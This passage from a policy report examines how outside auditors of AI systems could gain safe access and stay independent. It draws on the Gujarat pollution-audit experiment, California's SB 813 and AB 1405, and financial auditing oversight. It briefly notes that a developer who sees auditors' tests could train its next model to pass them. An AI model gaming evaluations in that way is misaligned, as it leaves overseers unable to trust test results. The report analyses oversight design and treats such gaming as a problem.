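3. The assessor grades the tool with a rubric called a maturity matrix. Each topic gets one grade for process and another for outcome, on a scale of lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. If the vendor never asked how recruiters draw up shortlists today, for instance, its process on that topic is lagging. If the recruiters' old method works better than the tool, so is the outcome.
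4. The assessor fills in a report template with recommendations and one of four overall verdicts: access was inadequate for an evaluation, the tool falls below baseline expectations, it meets them but not best practice, or it meets best practice.

The "inadequate access" verdict is a good idea, because an assessor who can't get the evidence has something to report other than a guess.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two real systems. One was a large company's tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already abandoned. The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second.

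The interviews revealed problems that no test of the model would have found. Leaders had pushed for the tagging tool to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. A designer said the team ended up "building something that no one was asking for". An end-user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people later on, but had no way to find out. Staff turnover had also left gaps in people's memory of the projects, so Kim and colleagues recommend starting such checks early, ideally before development begins.

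They then showed the method to six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. Most found it comprehensive and thought professionals could learn it easily. One repeatedly called it too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. A third expert could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to it.

This is thin evidence. The researchers collected no data, performance records or documentation in either trial, so they never tested the half of the method that grades outcomes. For the CV tool, that half would uncover the six-point gap. They also interviewed nobody from the communities affected, and found their experts through their own contacts and those people's contacts. A university centre sponsored by PricewaterhouseCoopers, which sells assurance services, helped fund the work. The trials suggest that structured interviews can expose bad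 management decisions, but they don't show whether the method makes systems safer or fairer.

### Why developers resist, and how they could give access safely

One objection to giving outsiders access is that it could expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept that output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and that auditors who work for several developers might carry know-how between them. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may leak more than auditors, because developers constantly try to recruit each other's researchers. Even so, auditors would add to the risk.

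Security is a harder problem, because a stolen model could hurt people outside the company. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers in 2023, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. The leak is a strong argument against giving outsiders their own copies, but they can examine a model without having one.

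Developers also hold personal data. Training data can contain private information, and an auditor checking how the CV tool treated real applicants needs records about them. Privacy law limits who may see some of this data.

Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They rate each type of access against risks such as theft of the model, tampering, and accidental exposure. They consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous. Read-only access to the internals carries a high risk of theft, and access to training data carries a high risk of accidental exposure. Queries are among the least risky types of access, but someone can still use a model's answers to train an imitation.

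The framework then matches each risk with safeguards and assigns responsibility for them to the developer alone or to both sides. To prevent theft, for example, the developer would keep the weights in a secure environment from which nobody can export them, both sides would log and review the auditor's sessions, and the contract would require the auditor to destroy data afterwards. Logins would expire automatically when the work ends.

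Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and their project had support from Google, a frontier developer. The researchers don't try to define how much access is sufficient. Their framework therefore helps a developer that has decided to give auditors access, but it won't settle a dispute with a developer that hasn't agreed to do so.

Several arrangements would let outsiders look closely without taking anything away:

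- The auditor runs tests on the developer's servers through a controlled connection. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if it allows any white-box analysis but no copying of the weights.
- The auditor writes tests using a mock model and mock data, and then submits them to run on the real ones. This could also protect personal data, provided that the results don't identify anyone.
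- The auditor works at the developer's offices, on monitored equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and companies planning a merger let separate "clean teams" read each other's secrets.

On-site review needs no new technology, although Casper and colleagues doubt that a developer could enforce its rules as firmly on visitors as on employees without some legal backing. Making remote access both flexible and secure is still a research problem. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a system designed to protect both sides' secrets, but Brundage and colleagues say the trials involved only small models that were not in commercial use.

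Both sides have secrets to protect. If the developer can watch the auditor's tests, it can train its next model to pass them, so Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that also prevent the developer from seeing the tests. These arrangements take up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a dedicated contact person, which should at least shorten the negotiations.

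### Redactions and refusals

Secure access doesn't settle how much the public gets to read. METR's readers, for instance, could not judge whether all of Anthropic's redactions were necessary. One remedy is to have someone else compare the full and published versions. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal for AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the unredacted report and could inspect the audit itself. Such a body could say publicly whether the redactions protected real secrets and whether the conclusion held up in light of the missing parts. Readers would then have to trust the oversight body, rather than the company or the auditor it hired.

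Buck notes that assessors withhold information too. Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities often leave out details of their own tests. They have good reasons, since a published test on biological weapons could help people who want to make them. But a check that covered only the company's redactions would miss what the evaluators left out.

If a developer refuses to show auditors something and gives no adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues would have them assume the worst, as happens in other kinds of auditing. Buck sees a drawback in this approach. AI Lab Watch, a project that scores developers, at first marked Google down on security because the company disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind found the scores less credible as a result. But an assessor who makes a best guess instead rewards companies for hiding bad news. The best approach may be to report inadequate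 access as a finding in its own right, as Kim and colleagues do. A public authority with the legal power to demand the evidence has less need to guess.

### Protecting researchers who were not invited

Many useful findings come from people who have no contract with the developer. A researcher who tries to make a public model misbehave may be breaking its terms of use, and the company could close the account or sue. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop that Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy helped organise wanted "safe harbours", meaning legal and technical protection for outside evaluators. Software security researchers already have some protection of this kind.

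They also have settled rules about whom to tell when they find a flaw. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind told the workshop that AI has no equivalent. If a flaw affects a model that hundreds of other companies have built into their products, it isn't clear whether the researcher should warn only the developer or those companies too.

A safe harbour needs limits, because a criminal could claim that an attack was research. Brundage and colleagues would protect only people who follow established good practice, and would try to ensure that victims still have someone to hold liable. Hurel and colleagues would protect evaluators through their contracts and require them to tell the developer about dangerous abilities within a set number of hours. That requirement makes sense for urgent dangers, but it would be a bad arrangement if the developer could then decide whether the public ever heard about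 them.

### Why findings expire

An auditor's conclusion about a system holds only while the system stays close to the state the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to list what it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system, and which changes would require a new review. If the company made one of those changes, the conclusion would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it.

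Different parts of a company change at different speeds, so one proposal is to review governance once or twice a year, add reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automatically monitor settings and behaviour that can change daily. The auditor must also be able to tell whether the model in use is still the one that was tested. At AAL-2, auditors would do this by recording a statistical signature of the tested model and comparing it with the deployed version.

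Aviation similarly requires an organisation to apply for an amended certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. But AI developers update their products far more often, and nobody has agreed how large a change has to be to invalidate an audit. If every small update did so, audit results would be worthless within days, but too high a threshold would let companies keep advertising a result for a system they had largely replaced. For the CV tool, retraining or any change to the ranking should probably trigger a new check, while a new screen layout probably shouldn't.

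Outsiders may also need access to models that newer versions have replaced. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping these models available to evaluators, because otherwise nobody can repeat the original tests to check the first auditor's findings.

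## Who should choose, pay and supervise the auditors?

Good access helps an auditor find faults, but whether the auditor reports them depends largely on who chose it, who pays it and whether anyone checks its work.

### Why an auditor may keep quiet

Suppose the vendor of the CV-screening tool hires an auditor for $50,000 a year. If the auditor reports the six-point gap between men and women, the vendor can hire someone else next year. The auditor would then lose its future fees from that vendor, and perhaps business from other vendors who hear about the report. An auditor with a reputation for leniency attracts clients, so auditors have a financial reason to be lenient even if nobody offers them a bribe.

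Brundage and colleagues support a ban on audit fees that depend on the result, but point out that the auditor may still believe its next contract depends on a favourable report. Selling advice to the same client adds to the pressure, because an audit firm may earn more from the advice than from the audit. Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, a company that sells AI audits, gives the example in *Schellman CEO* of a firm that evaluates safety controls it helped design, so that a bad report would criticise its own work.

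For evaluators of frontier developers, access can matter more than money. An evaluator that takes no fee still needs the developer's permission to test the next model, and Brundage and colleagues think this puts implicit pressure on evaluators to soften their conclusions. Some also rely on developers for expensive resources, such as the free computing that OpenAI gave METR's investigators after the attack on Hugging Face.

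### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors. They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain highly polluting factories must have a yearly audit. Normally the factory hires an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the factory and the regulator.

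Auditors were apparently skipping some of the measurements, despite rules that looked strict. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. The rules required auditors to have relevant degrees and to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

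The experiment covered 473 plants around two cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within about ten days.
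4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-checked a sample of those plants too, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported with what was in the air and water.

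| Readings under the old system | Over the legal limit, according to auditors | Over the legal limit, according to re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Particles in boiler smoke | 7% | 59% |
| All pollutants | About 16% | 44% |

For particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the re-checks. The auditors seem to have written down numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

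Under the old system, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted better auditors.

Pollution also fell. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest ones.

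The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. The average effect also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

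They put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a side payment from the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

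The study also lasted only two years, and the re-checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. About 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the new system did not clearly change that.

### What carries over to AI

AI companies usually choose and pay their auditors too, so the same conflict of interest arises. The results from firms that worked under both systems suggest that changing the terms of the work can help more than looking for unusually honest auditors.

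The measurements carry over less well. Gujarat had a legal limit for particles, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a standard way to measure them. One difference between an auditor's reading and a re-checker's could be chance, but not hundreds in the same direction. Tests of the CV tool can be re-checked in a fairly similar way, because a second auditor can submit the same pairs of applications and compare the gap. But without a legal limit on the gap, neither auditor can say whether the tool passes.

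Many questions about frontier models have no agreed measure. Whether a model gives meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon depends on who tests it, for how long, and how much help counts as meaningful, so two honest auditors could disagree. On such questions, a bonus for matching the re-checker would reward auditors for guessing the re-checker's opinion, which could be wrong. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. That could expose careless auditors, but it would not reveal a mistake that all auditors make.

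People re-checking an AI audit could still verify its factual parts, such as whether the auditor ran the tests it lists and whether running them again gives similar scores. The developer would need to keep the tested version available to them.

Random assignment would also be harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms and hundreds of broadly similar plants in the study's first year. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating frontier AI. A random draw could send experts on deceptive models to assess biological risks. A public body could instead choose among auditors with the right skills. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn about a client.

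In Gujarat, honest audit reports were sent to a regulator that could shut a plant down. Honest AI audits will probably have less effect if nobody with similar powers receives them.

### Who could pay instead

A company can fund its own audit without choosing the auditor or setting the fee if the money goes through a third party, as it would with a levy on developers. A levy of 0.2% on a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would raise $1 million, which is about the minimum that Brundage and colleagues guess an audit would cost at the second of their four assurance levels. The Gujarat experiment didn't test whether companies would accept a levy, because the researchers had raised the money for the central pool themselves.

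| Who pays | Money | Independence | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, directly | Easy to raise | Weak | Already common |
| All developers, through a levy | Steady; grows with the industry | Strong if an outside body chooses the auditors | Probably needs a law to include everyone |
| A regulator | Depends on its budget or fees | Strong towards developers, weaker towards politicians | Needs a law and staff to assign the work |
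| Insurers | Comes from premiums | Good for losses they would have to cover | Uncertain, as some insurers are excluding AI harms |
| Business customers | Large users could afford it | Good, but audits would follow buyers' interests | Hard to organise |
| Philanthropists | Limited; donors can stop | Strong on fees, weak on access | Already common |
| Taxpayers, through public auditors | Depends on the government | Strong on fees; access may need consent | Already exists in some countries |

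Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But that reason extends only to harms that lead to claims they must pay, and a woman who never learns why a CV-screening tool rejected her won't make a claim. Brundage and colleagues favour exploring audits paid for by insurers, but think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

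Evidence from credit ratings gives some support for having users pay for audits. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. But each customer has a reason to let others pay for an audit that benefits them all, and a developer that keeps its models for internal use has no customers who could pay.

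Philanthropy already pays for much of the outside evaluation of frontier AI, and developers also pay for some. Donations free evaluators from depending on fees, but a donor can't make a developer grant access. A public auditor can have that power, as the Netherlands Court of Audit does with government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute lacks it, but has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. They estimate that METR, a non-profit, has between 21 and 50 staff.

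We have too little evidence to rank these options with confidence. Brundage and colleagues recommended none of them in January, and called for urgent research and progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Funding audits through a levy, with a public body choosing the auditors and setting their fees, seems closest to what worked in Gujarat. The EU has adopted part of this idea for some AI systems that its AI Office supervises. The Commission picks the testing body, and the provider pays it.

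### Cooling-off periods, disclosure and accreditation

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between auditors and developers. These periods also stop former employees from judging their friends' work. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a legislative tracker's page on California's new law for AI auditors, shows how such a rule can be narrowed as a bill is amended. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months.

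The final version bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit. It also has a general ban on relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor could apparently ask the client for a job as soon as their work on the audit ends, unless the state decides that the general ban covers this.

Long waiting periods before former AI developer staff can work on audits make it harder to find auditors when few people have the skills. Brundage and colleagues suggest that someone who recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task on an audit without leading it. They take a similar approach to shares, which many frontier AI experts own. The lead auditor should hold no direct stake in the company under audit, and other team members should disclose any stake they have.

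Other professions often consider an audit firm's independence threatened if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A specialist firm whose only clients were five frontier developers would exceed that limit even if each paid an equal 20%. Brundage and colleagues say that the limit may need to be higher for AI, or that auditors may need other kinds of clients.

Disclosing such ties lets readers judge how far to trust a report, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Everyone in Gujarat's audit system knew that the factories paid the auditors, and the auditors still filed false readings.

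Accreditation is similarly limited, because a qualification does little to make an auditor report a fault unless the auditor could lose it for keeping quiet. Gujarat's auditors were certified and still underreported pollution. The programme that Brundage and colleagues propose should still help auditors find faults, since it combines a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics with specialist ones in fields such as biosecurity. It could also bring in academic researchers who have the technical skills but no audit training.

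That requires someone to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, the body that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. It would set standards that a government approves, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access, much as the engineering colleges repeated readings in Gujarat.

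They want many of the new body's board members to come from outside the AI and auditing industries, because the body could itself become too close to the AI companies or the auditors. They also want several governments to share the power to appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controls the body.

Creating such a body would take legislation. Until then, they would like AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good audits are. If AI companies provided much of that money, the assessors could face the same conflict of interest as the auditors they assess.

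### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes giving private organisations a bigger role than auditing: governments would license companies and non-profits to act as regulators. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) set out an early version of the idea. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the companies regulated.

The scheme has four parts:

1. The government decides what regulation must achieve, such as no unjustified discrimination in hiring.
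2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve this.
3. Each AI company must hire one of them, and may switch to another. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors the company and, with the government's authorisation, can fine it.
4. The government keeps measuring the results, and can suspend or revoke a private regulator's licence if they are poor.

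Hadfield and Clark think governments are too slow, and too weak at inventing technology, to write detailed technical rules for AI. Private standards bodies have more of the expertise, but nobody elected them to decide how much discrimination is acceptable. In a regulatory market, governments would make that choice, and private firms licensed as regulators would compete to find the best way to carry it out. Countries could also license different regulators to suit their own values, without agreeing on one set of rules.

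Their main worked example concerns biological weapons. A government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would license a company if its tests gave high confidence that skilled attackers couldn't get a model to help with certain biological weapons. The group would decide what "high confidence" meant and raise the standard as methods improved.

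Private regulators could compete by being lenient, since the companies they regulate choose them. Hadfield and Clark answer that every licensed regulator must achieve the government's goals, so regulators would compete only on cost and efficiency. But Gujarat's old system also had licensed private checkers, chosen by the companies, who could lose their licences for false reports. That threat had little effect when hardly anyone tested the reports. Hadfield and Clark's scheme therefore depends on the government measuring results well.

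A government's expert group could probably measure regulators' results in hiring by sampling the selection rates of each regulator's clients. Results are harder to measure for biological weapons, because a year without an attack could mean that a regulator is good or that it has been lucky. The group would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires some of the scarce expertise that the scheme is meant to save. Still, a government could more easily staff one expert group than test every model itself.

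### Can a weak audit be worse than none?

Critics such as Desai worry that a weak or narrow audit gives an unsafe system undeserved credibility. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 partly for this reason. She argued that a registry of auditors without clear standards would promote "inconsistent or questionable audit quality" and cause distrust. Her argument could be right even though the Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits.

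In Gujarat, the people closest to the false audits don't seem to have believed them. The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information, and the regulator gave most reports only a token review. So the main harm there may have been that factories paid for audits from which the regulator learned almost nothing. People who lived near the factories may have been easier to mislead.

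Even if auditors state their scope and assurance level clearly, a company can leave these caveats out of its advertisements. Supporters of AB 1405 reply that auditing has to start somewhere. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition told the same hearing that registered auditors could give the public the kind of confidence that audited accounts give businesses, and called the bill "a good first step". Auditors do learn by auditing, but they may not learn to report faults if their clients don't want them reported. Re-checks are a better answer, because they give auditors a reason to do the work properly.

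Weak audits are most dangerous when they bring a legal benefit. Brundage and colleagues say that giving developers broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. Without that benefit, a weak audit does less damage, especially if its readers know how weak it is.

### The White House accord and California's verifiers

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, large AI companies agreed to have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether their safety controls work. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An independent committee of each company's board would oversee the findings and the response. That may stop managers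 from hiding a bad report, but Desai mentions nothing like Gujarat's assigned auditors, fixed fees or re-checks. Her criticism seems fair, even though her firm would gain from stricter rules on who may audit.

California went further on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must write the criteria for designating these organisations and the procedures for suspending them or ending their designation, for example over conflicts of interest or false statements in audit reports. The company under assessment may pay the verifier at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Each verifier must report every year any funding changes that affect its independence.

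SB 813 also limits the risk of false credibility. The state must say prominently that it doesn't endorse any AI system. If someone sues over harm from a system, the court may consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive. The bill's early text was much riskier because it offered certified developers a defence.

However, developers don't have to use a verifier, and those that do can choose which one to hire. Verifiers can't be paid for results, but they may still hope for repeat business. The law also doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the verifiers' work, though the agency may be able to add this when it writes its criteria. The agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the verifiers' future clients will have a say in the standards for verifiers.

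AB 1405 adds some supervision. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the AI audits it covers. The agency can investigate alleged violations, remove auditors from the register and refer cases to the state's attorney general. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run.

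The register lets the public report misconduct, but a company has no reason to complain about a lenient auditor, and most other people will never see the evidence behind an audit. Useful complaints are most likely to come from the auditors' own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

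## What do financial auditing and bank supervision show?

Listed companies pay for their own audits, much as AI developers do, yet investors rely on audited accounts. Those accounts are also subject to other checks, several of which lawmakers added only after large frauds. Large banks are a closer parallel to an AI provider that assesses itself. They use their own models to measure how risky their loans are, and the results determine how much shareholders' money they must hold against losses.

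### Five layers of checking

Suppose a listed American company wants to report $100 million in sales. Its managers run controls, such as a rule that nobody may both record a sale and approve it. Internal audit, the third line in the three lines model, tests whether staff follow the controls. The board's audit committee, whose directors don't work for the company, hires the outside auditor and hears from both sets of auditors. The outside auditor examines a sample of the sales, asks some customers to confirm them and gives an opinion on the accounts.

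A public body then inspects the auditor's work. In the United States this is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which describes itself as a non-profit corporation that Congress set up to oversee audits and protect investors (PCAOB, 2025).

### Enron and Wirecard

Enron, a Texas energy company, collapsed in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated four years of profits by nearly $600 million. It had moved losses and debts into partnerships that looked independent, although its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran some of them. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist.

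| Layer | Enron | Wirecard |
|---|---|---|
| Management's controls | Executives had to review deals with Fastow's partnerships, but did so carelessly | The company could not properly document business it reported through partner firms abroad |
| Internal checks | Enron gave much of its internal audit work to its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen | Company lawyers in Singapore investigated suspected forgery in 2018, until Jan Marsalek, an executive who later fled, took charge |
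| Board | Directors set aside the conflict-of-interest rules so that Fastow could run the partnerships | The board had no audit committee until 2019 |
| Outside auditor | Andersen approved the accounts. In 2000 it earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron | EY approved the accounts for about ten years. For several of them it accepted a trustee's papers as proof of bank balances |
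| Public oversight | No public body inspected auditors; the big firms reviewed one another | The financial regulator banned bets against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against journalists who had reported suspected fraud |

At Andersen, a specialist objected to some of Enron's accounting, but the firm took him off the work after Enron complained and didn't report the fault he had found. EY, Wirecard's auditor, seems mainly to have failed to find the fault. When the banks that supposedly held Wirecard's money were finally asked about it in 2020, they replied that the documents were false. An auditor of an AI developer makes EY's mistake if it accepts a summary of test results without running any of the tests.

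More layers would not necessarily have helped, because the same executives supplied information to all of them. But an inner layer can work when it can report directly to the board. In 2002, Cynthia Cooper's internal audit team at the telephone company WorldCom uncovered a $3.8 billion fraud that Andersen, again the outside auditor, had missed, and Cooper reported it to the board's audit committee.

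Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a few weeks later. It changed every layer:

- The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the accounts, and can go to prison if they knowingly certify false ones.
- Managers must assess the company's financial controls each year, and at larger companies the outside auditor must give its own opinion on them.
- An audit committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, appoints and pays the auditor.
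- Auditors may not sell their audit clients most kinds of consulting, including internal audit work, and the partner in charge must change every five years.
- The PCAOB inspects the auditors, and a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers pays for most of its work.

The Act left the company paying its auditor, so it reduced the conflict of interest without removing it.

### How the PCAOB inspects an audit

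Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* explains that the PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones every three years. Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, mostly risky ones plus a few at random, and concentrate on areas where mistakes matter most, such as revenue, rather than repeating the whole audit.

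The most serious finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", means that the audit firm signed its opinion without enough suitable evidence to support it. The firm gets a draft of the inspection report and has 30 days to object. The board can then change the draft, and the firm can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the board, to review the result before publication. Criticism of the firm's quality controls stays secret unless the firm fails to fix the problem within a year.

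The latest results for the six largest firms came out on 13 August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these shares of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
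| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% | 256 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

Results elsewhere are worse. The PCAOB put the rate across all the firms it inspected at 39% in 2024, down from 46% the year before. It reports separately on audits of brokerage firms, and its inspectors found faults in 66% of those they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

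An audit can be deficient even when the accounts are accurate. If an auditor should have counted the stock in six of a company's warehouses but visited only two, the audit is deficient even if all the stock is where the company says it is. A clever fraud can also get past an auditor who did everything properly. And because inspectors seek out risky audits, we can't take the 8% rate as the rate for all the Big Four's audits. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) also warns that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm, though the Center represents the audit profession and has an interest in playing them down.

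This way of inspecting should suit AI, because an inspector can judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion without knowing whether the conclusion is true. METR did something similar when it criticised Anthropic's survey of 16 employees but still agreed with the company's conclusion.

### Did audits improve, or did the inspector soften?

EY credits its 5% rate to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) is sceptical of the Big Four's results because their combined rate fell to 8%, when the earlier trend would have taken it to between 14% and 17%. The PCAOB published a staff study explaining the previous year's improvement but nothing comparable for this one. The four firms' reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier. One possible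 explanation is that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings its staff had proposed.

The post describes this as speculation about a secret process. It also puts the odds that chance explains EY's improvement at 1 in 6,000, but even if chance is ruled out, the cause could be better audits, more lenient inspectors, or a change in which audits the inspectors picked. The Big Four's rate was also low in 2020, at 12%, before it rose. The trend elsewhere is less encouraging. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that audit regulators surveyed across 52 jurisdictions have had more inspections with at least one finding since 2022.

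The suspicion arises partly because the board has been under political attack. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it as part of a larger bill, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (Ho, 2025) reports that the budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026, and that the chair's pay fell by 52%. *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026) reports that the fee on companies and brokers fell by 18.4%, a larger percentage than the budget.

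In November the PCAOB approved a $350 million budget for 2027, about 12% less than in 2025 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The SEC must also approve the budget.

The board is also withdrawing some of its own checks. In June 2026 it proposed to drop a rule requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

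The board's legal position is more secure than this suggests. The administration's lawyers have defended the board in court, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump DOJ Defends Audit Board That Survived GOP Elimination Bid* (2025). In one lawsuit, an accountant is challenging the constitutionality of the board's funding, appointments and disciplinary tribunals. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) reports a June appeal ruling in that case, which decided only that the accountant could not sue under a false name.

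Outsiders can't tell from the latest deficiency rates whether audits got better, because the rates depend on both the auditors' work and the inspectors' strictness. Audit committees could find out more, because the law lets an audit firm show its clients the draft findings. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI should publish which draft findings it removes and why.

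### Do inspections improve audits?

The best evidence on whether inspection improves audits comes from countries that barred the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, from inspecting local firms that audited US-listed companies. China did this for years, and several European states did it for a time. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits.

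Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020) that a company's share price reacted more strongly to surprises in its profits after its auditor came under the inspection regime. This suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

Both studies measure audit quality indirectly, and countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways. Still, the results are consistent with the Gujarat experiment, in which a package of changes that included re-checks made auditors more truthful. The possibility of inspection, and not only inspection itself, seems to improve audits.

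In 2022, China let American inspectors see the files of Chinese companies' auditors, after Congress had threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges if China refused. The inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they examined there. A frontier developer that refuses to let anyone inspect its auditors faces no comparable threat.

### What an audit promises and what people expect

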